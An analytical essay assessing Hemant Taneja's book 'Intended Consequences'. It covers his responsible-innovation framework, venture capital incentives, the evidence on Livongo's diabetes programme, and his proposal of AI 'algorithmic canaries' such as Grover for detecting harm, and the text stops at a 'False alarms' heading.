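# Hemant Taneja's "Intended Consequences" and its framework of responsible innovation

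## The book and its case against "move fast and break things"

*Intended Consequences: How to Build Market-Leading Companies with Responsible Innovation* is a business book that the venture capitalist Hemant Taneja wrote with the journalist Kevin Maney. McGraw Hill published it in January 2022. Taneja argues that technology companies should work out their effects on society beforehand and choose business models that reward them for good effects, and that companies that do this will earn the most. He uses "responsible innovation" to mean building a company from the start for both financial return and benefit to society, while trying to foresee and avoid harm. He offers it as a replacement for "move fast and break things", an early Facebook motto that many other founders adopted.

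Taneja heads General Catalyst, an American venture capital firm, and was an early investor in Snap (the maker of Snapchat), the payments company Stripe and the diabetes-care company Livongo. In an interview that Luna (2024) presented, he said he grew up in a low-income household in Delhi, moved to Boston around 1990, earned five degrees at MIT and dropped out in 1999 to start a mobile-technology company. Maney wrote weekly about technology and society for Newsweek and had co-written an earlier book with Taneja.

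The argument depends on how a venture capital firm makes money. The firm raises money from institutions such as university endowments and pension funds and uses it to buy shares in young companies. Most of those companies return little, so a fund depends on the few that grow very large. A fund typically runs for about ten years. The firm takes a yearly fee and a share of the profit, often a fifth, which it earns by selling its shares once a company lists on a stock exchange or finds a buyer. In the same interview Taneja spoke of a "great responsibility" to deliver returns to the institutions behind the fund. He therefore has to show founders that doing good is profitable, rather than just ask them to give up profit for the public good.

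### From *Unscaled* to the book

The first book, Taneja and Maney's *Unscaled* (2018), is mostly optimistic. For a century, large companies had an advantage because they could spread the cost of factories and advertising over more customers. *Unscaled* argues that a small company can now rent what large companies had to build, such as computing power and access to customers, and use AI to fit its product to a narrow group. But in a passage on the media, Taneja and Maney wrote that the same process had damaged journalism and fed echo chambers, and they blamed policymakers for failing to think it through.

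A podcast that grew out of the book shifted the blame to the companies. The notes to one episode, All Turtles' *The Minimum Virtuous Product*, list Airbnb, Uber and Facebook as firms whose products had caused damage and turned the public against them. The title plays on "minimum viable product", the simplest version of a product that a company can release to learn whether customers want it. Taneja's "virtuous" version must also pass a test of its effects on people.

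Harvard Business Review then published his article *The Era of "Move Fast and Break Things" Is Over* in January 2019, "in the wake of the Facebook scandal", according to the magazine's summary. The article listed eight questions for investors to ask founders. The 2022 book turned those questions into a framework whose two pillars are a company's intentions and the business model that holds the company to them.

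The motto began as advice to engineers. Jocelyn Goldfein, then a director of engineering at Facebook, told a Stanford audience in *Lessons Learned from Breaking Things* (2013) how she caused a major problem in her fifth week at the company and discovered that her colleagues regarded taking risks as every employee's right. Facebook changed the wording in 2014 to "Move fast with stable infrastructure", according to the blog post *Move Fast, but Don't Break Things*. By 2019, then, Facebook had not used the original slogan for about five years. This does not really answer Taneja, who grants that Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, meant it for internal use. He objects that other founders took it up and rushed products to consumers without asking why the older, offline rules existed.

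### Speed, and what founders know

Taneja begins from two rules of thumb about computing. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, a 32-fold increase in ten years. Metcalfe's law is the idea that the value of a network grows roughly with the square of its users, because *n* users can form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Ten users can form 45 pairs, and a thousand can form 499,500. Cheap computing and network growth together let a company reach hundreds of millions of people in a couple of years, as Taneja (2021) said in the talk *Build, Don't Break*, so any harm in the product spreads just as quickly.

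The point about reach is sound, but the two laws add less to it than Taneja suggests, because neither is about harm. Metcalfe's law applies to harm only if damage also spreads through the connections between users. That is plausible for rumours or bullying, but much less so for a faulty glucose meter, which hurts its owners one at a time.

Metcalfe's law also casts doubt on another of his claims. In the 2019 article Taneja predicted that the market "will punish premature growth", since narrower and better services will replace poor ones. But if a network becomes more valuable as it grows, people who dislike it will stay because everyone they know is there. The same article calls Amazon, Google and Facebook "the monopolies of the 21st century", which is hard to reconcile with his prediction, because a monopoly's customers have no alternative to switch to.

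Taneja holds that the vast majority of founders do not mean to harm anyone, according to Stanford eCorner's *Focus on Mindset and Mechanisms* (2021). His main case is Facebook, which the 2019 article describes as "statistically virtuous": most people use it for harmless things, such as keeping up with childhood friends in India, while a small number of bad actors do great damage. Taneja said in 2021 that its founders "did not know what they were getting into". He compared them to the inventors of the internal combustion engine, who could not have known about climate change. He asks the next generation for "reasonable foresight", a standard he credits to the former US chief data scientist DJ Patil.

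This may well be right about the Facebook of 2004, but it fits the later company badly. In autumn 2021, a few months before the book came out, former employee Frances Haugen released internal documents. They revealed that Facebook had "privately and meticulously tracked real-world harms exacerbated by its platforms" and ignored warnings from its own staff, according to a Washington Post summary quoted in Christianity Today. A Los Angeles jury later found that Meta, as the company is now called, had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being. A judge refused to overturn the $6 million verdict against Meta and Google (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). Meta has appealed (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026), so the finding may not stand.

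The notes to that podcast episode sort online harms into three classes: unintended, intended and legal, and intended and illegal. Foresight helps only with the first. A company that already knows what its product does needs a reason to stop, and the book's argument on this point is better than its argument about innocent founders. In an excerpt published by the trade site 3D InCites (2022), Taneja writes that "financial results almost always trump good intentions", so a company has to earn its money from its good effects or it will eventually have to choose between profit and those effects. His example of a business that fails this test is advertising, which he called "misaligned" in the 2021 talk because the people who pay are not the people who use the product. This explains Facebook's conduct without assuming anything about what its founders knew.

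Reasonable foresight is also difficult, even for an investor with good reason to look. In 2018 Taneja and Maney wrote that Snap made its money "not by selling ads" but by renting its platform to media companies. Snap had reported in filings for its 2017 stock-market listing that nearly all of its revenue came from advertising.

### Higher stakes, and who should act

When Taneja entered the business, around 2000, startups sold software that made doctors, teachers or supply-chain managers more efficient. Now they set up the health services, insurers, banks and schools themselves. By Taneja's rough estimate, the old companies competed for perhaps 1% of an industry's budget and the new ones compete for all of it, which is why he now sees companies worth $100 billion where $1 billion used to be impressive. A games company can try out features on its users and drop the ones that fail, but a school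 that does this is experimenting with its students' education. Taneja wrote in General Catalyst's *An Open Invitation to Embrace Responsible Innovation* that "move fast and break things" is an engineering design principle and "not a society design principle".

This is the best-supported part of the case, and it holds whether or not responsibility is profitable. Taneja's own examples show how quickly a company can stop being a good example. In March 2021 he listed Robinhood, the share-trading app, beside Stripe and Livongo as an innovator in a regulated market. Less than a year later, his book used Robinhood as a warning in the chapter *Innovate for Individual Impact*.

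Taneja's open letter argues that investors should take this on, rather than leaving it to governments alone, because a regulator could once send experts to a company's campus to watch it work, but with AI there is little to watch except servers. This argument is weak as stated, since regulators also demand documents and question staff, and bank supervisors never learned much from physical inspection. A more modest argument would be that laws usually trail a new technology by several years, during which investors sit on the board and see the accounts. Taneja still wants regulators involved, and the 2019 article urges founders to talk to them early and continually.

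### "Allowed to compound"

Taneja connects ethics to money in the same open letter. He writes that the best investments compound over long periods, and that the only companies "allowed to compound for a long time" are those that serve the long-term interests of society. A stake that grows 25% a year is worth about nine times its starting value after ten years and about 87 times after twenty. If irresponsible companies fail in their second decade, they lose most of the value they could have reached.

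The arithmetic is fine, but the premise about society is an assertion. It depends mostly on the word "allowed", which implies that somebody does the allowing. If regulators cannot see into these companies and customers cannot leave a dominant network, it is not obvious who that would be.

Facebook is again the natural test, since Taneja chose it. In August 2026 Meta settled with US state attorneys general over teenagers' mental health and took a charge of $9.89 billion, roughly equal to its net profit for the whole quarter. Operating profit fell 37%, but without the charge it would have risen about 11%. Meta (2026) reported that revenue rose 26% that quarter to $64.6 billion, and Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026) reports that daily users of Meta's apps rose 3% to 3.64 billion. The company's cash did run short that quarter, but Gerut (2026), in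 *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, attributes that to AI spending as well as settlements.

So society did send a large bill, which gives Taneja's claim some support, but it came 22 years after the company's founding and did not stop it from growing. The combustion engine fits his claim even less well, because carmakers and oil companies kept growing for about a century while other people bore the harm to the climate. He could reply that the consequences are still to come, but if "a long time" has no limit, no company could ever count against the claim. A fair test would follow many companies, harmful and beneficial, over decades. Taneja's articles and talks include no such test, and the third chapter of *Intended Consequences* uses a successful company, Tesla, to illustrate how the market rewards those who solve hard problems.

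Early investors may also sell their shares before the harm comes to light. An investor who backed Facebook in 2005 could sell when it went public in 2012, long before the scandal that prompted Taneja's article and fourteen years before the settlement. Investors who sell early bear the cost of later trouble only if buyers expect it and pay less for the shares, but Taneja is concerned with harms that people do not foresee.

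Taneja partly answered this when he told the Stanford audience that General Catalyst looks for "endurance strategies" instead of exits, and raises money from long-term investors so that it can stay with companies after they go public. A firm that holds its stake for twenty years shares the long-term consequences. But most venture funds are not set up to hold that long, and Livongo, his favourite success, merged in an $18.5 billion deal about seven years after it was founded.

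### The quarrel with Friedman

Taneja concludes in the book's first chapter that investing for returns and investing for impact are "now the same thing". He contrasts this view with the philosophy of the economist Milton Friedman, which McGraw Hill calls "dead and buried" in its summary of *Intended Consequences*.

Friedman's position is narrower than the one Taneja rejects. His 1970 New York Times essay, *A Friedman doctrine*, argues that a corporate executive is an employee of the owners and should run the business as they wish. That will generally mean making as much money as possible within the law and "ethical custom", and in open competition "without deception or fraud". Owners may choose another goal, such as running a hospital, and a proprietor may spend his own money as he likes. Friedman objected to an executive spending other people's money on social goals of his own choosing.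 He argued that such an executive is in effect levying a tax and deciding how to spend it, though nobody elected him and he has no special knowledge of how to cure inflation or poverty.

Friedman also allowed that a large employer may benefit from paying for amenities in its town, since they help it attract staff and may lower its wage bill. He called this self-interest and objected only to presenting it as social responsibility. If Taneja is right that responsible companies earn the most, Friedman would have approved of their conduct. *Who is Milton Friedman*, a textbook chapter from Boise State, makes the more general point that the distance between Friedman and stakeholder theory, the view that a company owes something to everyone it affects, may be exaggerated.

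Taneja and Friedman disagree only when profit and benefit conflict, and Taneja knows this sometimes happens. His 2019 article tells founders that a virtuous product may force them to grow more slowly, and the excerpt on business models warns of a "devil's choice" between money and intentions. Read alongside those passages, "the same thing" describes what a well-designed company should achieve, not how markets already work. When the design fails, Taneja again faces Friedman's question of whose returns he is giving up and who asked him to, which is awkward for someone who invests other people's money.

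Friedman left it to government to set the rules. Taneja's best reply is that staying within them is a poor safeguard when a product reaches a hundred million people before any rule covers it.

### An older meaning of the term

Taneja's open letter suggests that the term "responsible innovation" may be new. In European research policy it was about a decade old. The European Commission announced in 2011 that it would reorganise its research programme around "responsible research and innovation", as a British research-assessment case study, REF's *Responsible Innovation*, records. In 2013 Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten published the framework that scholars in the field still use, in the journal *Research Policy*. It has four parts:

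- anticipation, which means looking systematically for possible side effects
- inclusion, which means bringing outsiders into the process and deciding how early they join
- reflexivity, which means knowing the limits of one's own knowledge and accepting that others may see the problem differently
- responsiveness, which means being able to change course when the answers are unwelcome

Taneja's version is strong on anticipation and contributes something to responsiveness, mainly through measurement, but it is weak on inclusion. The scholars wanted the people affected by an innovation to take part in the discussion, while Taneja asks founders to think about those people and leaves the answers to the founders and their investors. He also adds a focus on the business model to the scholars' principles. IMD's *Embedding responsible innovation in corporate strategy* (2024), an article from a Swiss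 business school, reports that most big corporations have not adopted those principles. It points to the gap between ethics and profit, and to the competitive value of the information that corporations would have to share. It also places the best opportunity in the "idea phase", when founders are just launching a company, which is when a venture capitalist has the most say.

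## What the book asks founders and investors to do

Taneja's framework has two parts, mindset and mechanism. Mindset is the intention to do good and to keep the company going for decades. He expects this intention to make the company's leaders think about what could go wrong. Mechanism is the business model and the measurements that hold the company to that intention. In the excerpt that 3D InCites published, he writes that stakeholder capitalism, conscious capitalism and corporate social responsibility mostly lacked mechanisms and relied on good intentions.

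Taneja claims that money usually outweighs good intentions. For example, a company that sells electricity may want its customers to use less of it, but it loses revenue on every unit they save. In a good year the managers may accept that, but in a bad year they will cut the energy-saving programme, even if their intentions haven't changed. If the company instead earns a share of what its customers save on their bills, a bad year gives the managers a reason to help customers save more energy.

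Taneja adds that good mechanisms won't matter if the mindset is shallow or the culture toxic. This seems right, since staff who don't care about a goal can usually find a way to meet the metric without achieving the goal.

### Virtuous products and consequence indicators

The minimum virtuous product applies this thinking to a company's first release. Taneja defined it in 2019 as a new offering that is tested for its effect on stakeholders and has built-in guards against harm. The book keeps the phrase, which appears in the chapter opening in O'Reilly's *Principles and Practices of Responsible Innovation*. "Minimum virtual products" in the 3D InCites excerpt is a misprint.

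Taneja's example is a startup that works on human longevity. He would want its first product to address how people will live longer when automation leaves them less work, and whether the rich will live two or three times as long as the poor. A ten-person company can't settle either question, so in practice an investor would check whether the founders have thought about them.

Testing early also has a statistical limit. If a product seriously harms one user in 10,000, a pilot with 500 users has only about a 5% chance of revealing even one case. Small trials that catch common harms still miss the rare ones that grow into scandals when a product reaches millions of people. Founders therefore have to rely more on the guards and on monitoring after launch than on the test.

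Taneja proposes that companies track their effect on society as they already track sales, using numbers he calls key consequence indicators (KCIs). McGraw Hill's summary of *Intended Consequences* gives three examples: the product's effect on customers' energy consumption, whether people across socioeconomic groups use it equally, and whether it is solving the social problem it is meant to address.

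Some of these are much harder to measure than others. A company can read energy use off a meter. To check for equal use, it has to know its customers' incomes, which many people would rather not disclose. And to know whether it is solving a problem, it has to estimate what would have happened without the product, which usually takes a comparison group and sometimes a randomised trial.

### The eight questions

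The eight questions of the 2019 article are, in order:

1. What change in society does the founder want to create? Taneja looks for someone who has thought about second- and third-order effects, and above all for empathy.
2. How will the company sustain the virtue of its product? Founders need a plan for the worst case, such as gene editing that only wealthy families can buy for their children.
3. How does the product achieve the greatest impact on each individual? He favours companies that serve a narrow group of people precisely.
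4. What is the optimal growth rate, and how will the founders keep themselves accountable as they grow?
5. What is the company's framework for using data and AI responsibly?
6. Does the business help others to innovate? He borrows a test from Bill Gates, who said that a company is a platform only when its users gain more economic value than the company itself is worth.
7. How does the company define and promote diversity? All-male founding teams had received 79% of the previous year's venture capital, and all-female teams less than 3%.
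8. How does the company respond to regulation and to the various people it affects? Founders should know the main decision-makers in their market before a crisis forces them to meet.

Taneja later sorted the questions into mindset and mechanism, but most are about what a founder thinks, and a founder who has read the article can prepare good answers. The second and fourth questions are harder to answer with talk alone.

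Under the second, Taneja called Facebook "statistically virtuous" because most of its uses are harmless. He wants products to be "comprehensively virtuous" instead, because harm grows with the number of users even when the proportion of malicious ones stays the same. If one person in 10,000 is malicious, a service with 10,000 users has one such person, and Meta, with 3.64 billion daily users, has 364,000. But the telephone and the postal service also fail this standard, and few people would want to be without them. He can reasonably demand that a company's safeguards grow as fast as its user base.

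The fourth question is about the optimal growth rate, for which Taneja offers no formula. He says it depends on how fast the company has to hire, how complex its service is, how much capital it needs to expand, and how large, mature and competitive the market is. He objects to investors who push for expansion in ways that hurt the first customers, especially in healthcare and finance, where a half-finished product can do real damage.

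A company that triples its revenue every year is 81 times as large after four years, while one that doubles every year takes a little over six years to reach that size. An investor with a ten-year fund can accept that delay if the market is still open at the end of it. If a faster rival has taken the customers by then, the careful company gets nothing. Taneja's advice to grow more slowly therefore costs investors little in markets with room for several companies, but a great deal in markets where one company takes all, which include the social networks that prompted the article.

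### What investors and boards should do

Taneja co-wrote a follow-up article for Harvard Business Review, *Managing the Unintended Consequences of Your Innovations*, which is available from The Wealth Advisor. It asks founders to include possible harms in their pitch materials and investors to investigate them during due diligence, before investing. It says both should treat this analysis as seriously as any other business metric. After the investment, it says, the company should consider having a board sub-committee, or even an independent body, govern how it handles unintended consequences.

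The article also lists types of harm to look for, including misinformation, concentrated market power, privacy breaches, inequality at work, reduced access to essential goods, social isolation and environmental damage. The list is useful in due diligence because it prompts investors to ask about harms the founder would not have brought up.

The book gives the board a larger job. According to the opening of O'Reilly's *Culture and Governance* chapter, a company's culture preserves its mindset and its governance protects its mechanisms. Directors have to understand how the business model and metrics support the company's intentions, "and then defend those elements when they come under pressure". Culture typically comes first, and it should drive away people who don't accept the company's ethos.

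Taneja's advice to startups is in tension with this. He told the Stanford audience in 2021 that building a very young company is "actually not about governance", because everything still has to be figured out, and he warned against too much "governance tax" early on. This is sensible management advice, but a company chooses its business model in those same years. Winterberg, Manley and colleagues (2020) point out in *Responsible Investing in Tech and Venture Capital*, a Harvard review, that young ventures typically have no working risk-management or public-affairs staff. By the time a board committee exists to protect the mechanism, the company may have depended on the wrong one for years.

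Venture investors often hold board seats, and they profit if the company drops a costly safeguard and grows faster. Taneja has tried, in one case, to change how investors are paid. The sponsor of a SPAC, a listed shell company that merges with a private one to take it public, normally receives about 20% of the shell's shares even if the other investors later lose money. Taneja said he had raised a SPAC that drops this payment and pays its sponsor only as the shares rise. This ties the sponsor's reward to the shareholders' return, but not to effects on the public.

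### Livongo as a worked example

Taneja returns to Livongo more often than to any other company. He planned it around 2012 with Glen Tullman, a health-technology executive whose son has diabetes. Its members receive a glucose meter that uploads every reading over the mobile network. When a reading is dangerously high or low, a coach contacts the member within minutes. Livongo aimed to let people stop thinking about the disease all day, and to cut $100 billion from the roughly $350 billion that people with diabetes and related conditions cost the US health system.

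In American healthcare, one party often benefits, another pays and a third decides. Livongo therefore sold first to self-insured employers, which pay their workers' medical bills themselves instead of buying insurance. Such an employer spends less if workers with diabetes stay healthier, so it has a financial reason to buy whatever improves their health. This clever choice of customer shows the book's idea of mechanism at its best.

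The incentive is weaker than it first looks, though. Programmes of this kind mostly charge a fee per user per month, according to Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Digital Diabetes Management Solutions* (2024), an independent assessment of eight such products. So the company earns more when more people sign up, whether or not they get healthier. Health affects revenue only if employers notice the programme isn't working and cancel. Employers also see only part of the benefit, since the worst complications of diabetes take years to develop and people change jobs.

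An obvious KCI for Livongo is the average fall in its members' HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over about three months. HbA1c is the usual measure of blood glucose control, and Livongo's chief medical officer told Collective Health, a health-benefits company, that Livongo judged itself on whether it improved members' control and made their lives easier.

That number would not show how much patients improve without the product, which a randomised trial can measure. In *Evaluation of a Diabetes Remote Monitoring Program Facilitated by Connected Glucose Meters*, Amante, Harlan and colleagues (2021) ran such a trial with 119 patients who had poorly controlled type 2 diabetes at a specialist centre in Massachusetts. One group used Livongo for six months and then returned to usual care, while the other received usual care first and then used Livongo. In the first six months, HbA1c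 fell by 1.1 percentage points in the Livongo group and 0.8 points in the usual-care group. The difference between the groups was small enough to be due to chance.

Measuring members alone would have meant crediting Livongo with the full 1.1 points, although nearly three quarters of that improvement would probably have happened anyway. People tend to join a study or a health programme when their readings are unusually bad, and such readings often improve by themselves. Taneja's own claims have this problem. In General Catalyst's *Teladoc Health + Livongo* (2020), he cited members' weight loss and lower blood pressure. According to the footnote, the blood-pressure result came from a six-week study that Livongo prepared, in people who started with high readings. He also reported a "55% improvement" on a scale of depression, anxiety and stress, but according to the footnote, 55% of members improved,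 by an unstated amount.

The trial is not a clear failure for Livongo. It compared Livongo with usual care from specialists, which is better than most patients get, and it tested a 2015 version with no phone app. Amante and colleagues designed the trial to detect a difference of a full point, so 119 patients were too few to confirm a smaller one. The Peterson Health Technology Institute reads the trial as showing that the benefit had disappeared by twelve months, which seems too harsh. Both groups had used Livongo by then, so their results would be similar even if it worked and the effect lasted.

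An indicator that tracks only members also leaves out everyone who never joins. In a presentation for the City of Boston, Teladoc Health (2022), which by then owned Livongo, counted 1,854 people it could recruit to the diabetes programme. Of these, 241 had enrolled and 160 (under 9%) had started using it. Among those 160, 98% had used their device in the past 90 days. A dashboard of active users would show this high rate of use but omit the more than 90% of potential recruits who had not started using the programme.

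Equal use, which the publisher gives as an example of a KCI, is even harder to judge. The institute reviewed 69 articles on digital diabetes programmes, and only 24 reported participants' race or ethnicity. Most of those 24 described studies with mainly white participants.

A better indicator would compare all eligible workers whose employers have bought Livongo with similar workers whose employers have not, and break the results down by income. This would cost more and require data that Livongo doesn't hold. The result would also be less flattering to Livongo, which is a good reason for someone outside the company to calculate it.

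The evidence on costs goes against Taneja's hopes. The institute estimates that if a quarter of eligible people in a million-member health plan joined programmes like Livongo, at $64 a month each, spending would rise by $5.1 million in the first year. With about 10,700 people enrolled, the programmes would charge $768 per person for the year and save roughly $290 of each person's medical bills. The institute found that these programmes improve only slightly on usual care, though people with high HbA1c who are just starting insulin may gain more. Fierce Healthcare's *Diabetes management tools not worth the cost, study finds* reports that digital health companies called the analysis "flawed". Teladoc had not submitted any data for it.

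Teladoc has since moved towards a stricter mechanism, launching a service in July 2026 with "100% fees-at-risk", according to *Teladoc Health Unveils Teladoc One to Deliver Connected, Adaptive Virtual Care* (Pennic, 2026). Under such contracts, the seller can lose its fee if it misses agreed targets. This is much closer to what the book recommends than a monthly charge per user, but only if the targets account for improvement patients would have made anyway.

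### Did the companies win?

Livongo's financial success at first looked like proof of the argument. The company started in 2013, went public in 2019 and merged with Teladoc in October 2020 in the $18.5 billion deal. Taneja joined the combined company's board. In *Livongo's lead investor on what the next model of care could look like*, he told Lovett that the result would be a health system worth "$35, $40 billion" and that he hoped it would be a blueprint.

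In the first quarter of 2022, Teladoc reduced the recorded value of its Livongo purchase by $6.6 billion. Its shares opened at $56.96 on the day of the announcement and at $31.52 the next morning, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Teladoc slashes earnings outlook, takes $6.6B hit on Livongo acquisition*. Write-downs for the full year totaled $13.4 billion, or 72% of the price of Livongo. Healthcare Dive put the year's net loss at $13.7 billion on revenue of $2.4 billion.

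Four years later, the company has barely grown. In July 2026, it cut its revenue forecast for the year to between $2.36 and $2.45 billion. In *Teladoc lowers revenue outlook amid BetterHelp demand headwinds*, Olsen (2026) attributes the cut largely to BetterHelp, Teladoc's mental-health business, so Livongo did not cause that part of it. In October, Vaidya (2026), in *Teladoc unveils remote monitoring, ambient AI features*, still described Teladoc as working to recover from "significant financial setbacks".

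The write-downs reflect the price more than the product. Teladoc agreed the deal during the pandemic, when investors valued online medicine very highly, and it paid mostly in its own expensive shares. Livongo's early backers did very well if they sold soon afterwards. Those who kept their shares, in line with Taneja's "endurance strategies", lost most of the shares' value.

The book's author note names other General Catalyst investments as "market-leading companies", and their later records vary widely:

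- Olive, which automated hospital paperwork, reached a valuation of $4 billion in 2021. It cut about 450 jobs in 2022 and closed in October 2023.
- Snap's shares rose from $17 at its 2017 listing to more than $80 in September 2021, then ended 2022 below $10. The company made a loss every year from its listing through 2024. New Mexico's attorney general sued it in 2024, alleging that its design helped predators to extort children, and Snap has contested the case.
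- Ro, an online clinic whose co-founder Zach Reitano the book quotes on culture, raised money at a valuation of about $7 billion in early 2022 and later moved heavily into weight-loss drugs.
- Stripe fell from a valuation of $95 billion in 2021 to $50 billion in 2023, and was back at $91.5 billion by February 2025.

These results are fairly normal for a venture portfolio and are weak evidence either way. The note lists these companies as investments, not as models of responsibility. Taneja also chose his examples after they had done well, near the top of a boom in technology shares, so some were bound to fall. A fair test would have to rate startups before anyone knew which would succeed.

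Winterberg and colleagues report that listed companies that manage the social and environmental issues most relevant to their industry tend to earn higher returns than their peers. That is encouraging for Taneja, but the profits may lead to the better conduct, since a profitable company can more easily afford it. They found no comparable data on startups.

The closest evidence on venture capital is less favourable. In *Impact Investing* (2021), Brad Barber, Adair Morse and Ayako Yasuda compared traditional venture funds with those that pursue a social goal alongside profit. The impact funds returned 4.7 percentage points a year less, and investors' choices between funds suggest they knowingly accepted a return 2.5 to 3.7 points lower. Over ten years, a gap of 4.7 points is the difference between tripling money at 12% a year and doubling it at 7.3%.

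Taneja could fairly object that many of these funds back companies whose good works cost money, while he looks for companies that earn more by doing good. General Catalyst also does not present itself as an impact fund. But this narrows his claim from "impact and returns go together" to the claim that a skilled investor can find the cases where they do. Livongo's case suggests that even an investor who helped design the company can overestimate both its impact and its returns.

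## What the book says about AI and data

Measuring a product's real effect, as the Livongo trial did, is slow and expensive. In the eighth chapter of *Intended Consequences*, Taneja proposes that companies do part of this work with "algorithmic canaries", AI systems they build to check another AI system, or their whole business, and to warn managers of harm. The name comes from the canaries that miners took underground because poisonous gas affected the birds first.

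### From a bald referee to a warning system

The chapter, as excerpted in O'Reilly's *Algorithmic Canaries*, opens with a Scottish football club, Caley Thistle, which bought a camera system from the Israeli company Pixellot. The system's AI follows the ball, so the club needs no camera operators. When a bald man refereed a match, the AI could not tell his head from the ball. In *AI Gone Wild*, a longer excerpt from the chapter, Taneja (2022) grants that this did little damage and that Pixellot said it could fix the error. He tells the story because the system's makers had never considered the problem.

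His second example is translation. English nouns have no gender but German and French nouns do, so a system translating from English has to choose one. Researchers at the University of Cambridge found that such systems tend to make a cleaner female and an engineer male. Retraining can correct this, but a popular system could spread the stereotype widely before anyone noticed.

Taneja concludes that people cannot do the checking themselves. Translation systems learn from hundreds of billions of words, more than anyone could read, and even diverse and diligent makers "will inevitably miss something". He argues that only another AI can search billions of data points for signs of trouble.

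Taneja's own examples don't support so strong a claim. Anyone watching the match could see the camera's mistake, and a tester can expose the translation bias by entering a few hundred sentences about cleaners and engineers and counting the genders in the translations. People can also check 2,000 randomly chosen translations and estimate how often a fault occurs to within about two percentage points. But Taneja is right about rare harms. A sample of this size can miss them, as a small pilot does, and only software can check the rest of the translations.

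### Building a canary

A company first has to choose which harms to look for. Taneja regards ESG, the environmental, social and governance checklist that many investors use, as a starting point that is too general for training software. He offered a more specific list in the January 2021 article on unintended consequences. His co-author was Nitin Nohria, who had until recently been dean of Harvard Business School, according to General Catalyst's *Putting Algorithmic Canaries into Practice* (2021). They list seven harms, from misinformation to environmental damage, and call the list incomplete. The shorter list in the book excerpt adds racial discrimination but omits market power, which a venture fund's most successful companies are especially likely to gain.

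Engineers then build the canary during early product development. Taneja warns that adding one later is "probably too late". He and Nohria explain in an article reprinted by The Wealth Advisor that once a technology is entrenched, the company has financial interests that are hard to unwind. Next, the company tracks the canary's output as a key consequence indicator. Finally, managers act on the alarm, though the excerpt does not specify who must respond or how quickly.

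Taneja's idea of an algorithmic canary was looser at first. In *Algorithmic Canaries*, an All Turtles podcast episode from September 2018, the canaries were warning signs that Facebook should have noticed, and AI was a tool for measuring a product's impact. By 2021, he was using "canary" to mean the AI itself.

To show that companies can build such software, Taneja points to two that sell something similar. Noodle.ai monitors factory machines, trucks and the weather to predict supply problems, and Sprinklr collects customers' posts, reviews and calls to spot complaints about a brand. But both look for trouble that costs their clients money, and clients usually have records of past breakdowns and complaints to learn from, while few companies have similar records of social isolation. Taneja's case therefore depends largely on Grover, his only example of software that detects harm to the public.

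### Who measured Grover

Taneja writes that Grover, a program from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, can find AI-generated fake news among real reports and block it. He adds that a study by Brookings, a Washington think tank, found it "92 percent accurate".

The figure is genuine, but Grover's own makers measured it. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) reported 91.6% for the largest version. The excerpt does not name the Brookings study, which may have just repeated the number. Taneja's remark about the "quirks and traits" of AI-written news closely follows the wording of the makers' project page, *Grover* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019).

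Grover can write news articles and detect machine-written ones. The researchers had it write articles from the headlines and other details of real news stories. They trained each detector on 5,000 of these and 5,000 human-written articles, then tested it on 8,000 more, half of each kind, so guessing would score 50%. Detectors built on other models scored between 63.8% and 70.1% on text from the largest Grover, although the paper's abstract gives 73% for the best one. A smaller Grover scored 79.5% on the same text.

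Grover chooses each word from only the likeliest candidates, those whose probabilities add up to, say, 96%. Human writers sometimes choose a word from the other 4%. If each word a person writes has a 96% chance of being among the likely ones, the probability of writing 500 words without a single unlikely one is 0.96<sup>500</sup>, or about one in 730 million. An article with no unlikely words is therefore almost certainly machine-written. But a detector can identify such an article only if it ranks words much as the writer did, which Zellers and colleagues suggest is why Grover is best at detecting text written by Grover.

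A detector does much worse when it has seen few examples from the system it has to catch. In a further experiment, accuracy was around 50% when the detector had seen few articles from the largest Grover, and rose to around 78% when the researchers added articles from a smaller version. A company that checks its own AI can produce as many examples as it likes, so this is less of a problem for Taneja than it looks. Some of a detector's skill also carries over to similar systems. A Grover detector recognised news written by OpenAI's GPT-2 with 96% accuracy.

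A more important limitation is that Grover judged whether a person or a machine wrote an article, not whether the article was true. A detector of this kind passes a lie written by a person and flags an accurate report written by a machine. *Facts and fabrications*, from MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, describes later detectors with the same weakness, which tended to label machine-written news as fake whether or not it was true. Taneja wants canaries to catch episodes like the foreign use of Facebook to influence elections, but Zellers and colleagues noted in 2019 that people still wrote most online disinformation. They said the same method could be trained to spot human-written disinformation, but the 92% result came from a different test.

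Detection of machine-written text got worse after the book was published, then much better. Research at Georgia Tech found that existing misinformation detectors were less effective on text from ChatGPT and similar models, according to AIhub's *Understanding AI-generated misinformation and evaluating algorithmic and human solutions* (2023). In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas found that the best commercial detector made almost no errors on medium and long passages. In another 2025 study, Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer asked five people who often write with chatbots to judge whether 300 articles were machine-written, and the group's majority vote was wrong about only one.

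So Taneja was right that the technology was possible, at least for detecting authorship. But authorship is now a poorer guide to harm, since so many honest people write with AI. *Human vs. Machine Deception* (Jaeger, Ibeneye and colleagues, 2026) studies how to tell AI-written fake news from human-written fake news, but even a perfect method for this would not identify which stories are true.

### Harms without examples

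Software of this type learns from labelled examples. Villasenor (2020) explains in Brookings' *How to deal with AI-enabled disinformation* that a detector for false claims about a drug needs many posts already marked true or false. Nobody has such examples for a harm they haven't foreseen, so engineers who had not thought of bald referees would not have trained a canary to look for them.

Software that flags anything unusual, or collects complaints as Sprinklr's does, could have caught the referee error. It would probably have missed the translation bias, because each user sees only a few sentences and the pattern appears only across thousands. Taneja also wants canaries to identify indirect effects, such as what happens to a city when online shopping closes its stores. An online retailer would see its sales rise, but it wouldn't have the data on rents, jobs and tax receipts that would show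 the harm. Even with that data, an economist would have to work out how much of the harm the retailer caused.

### False alarms

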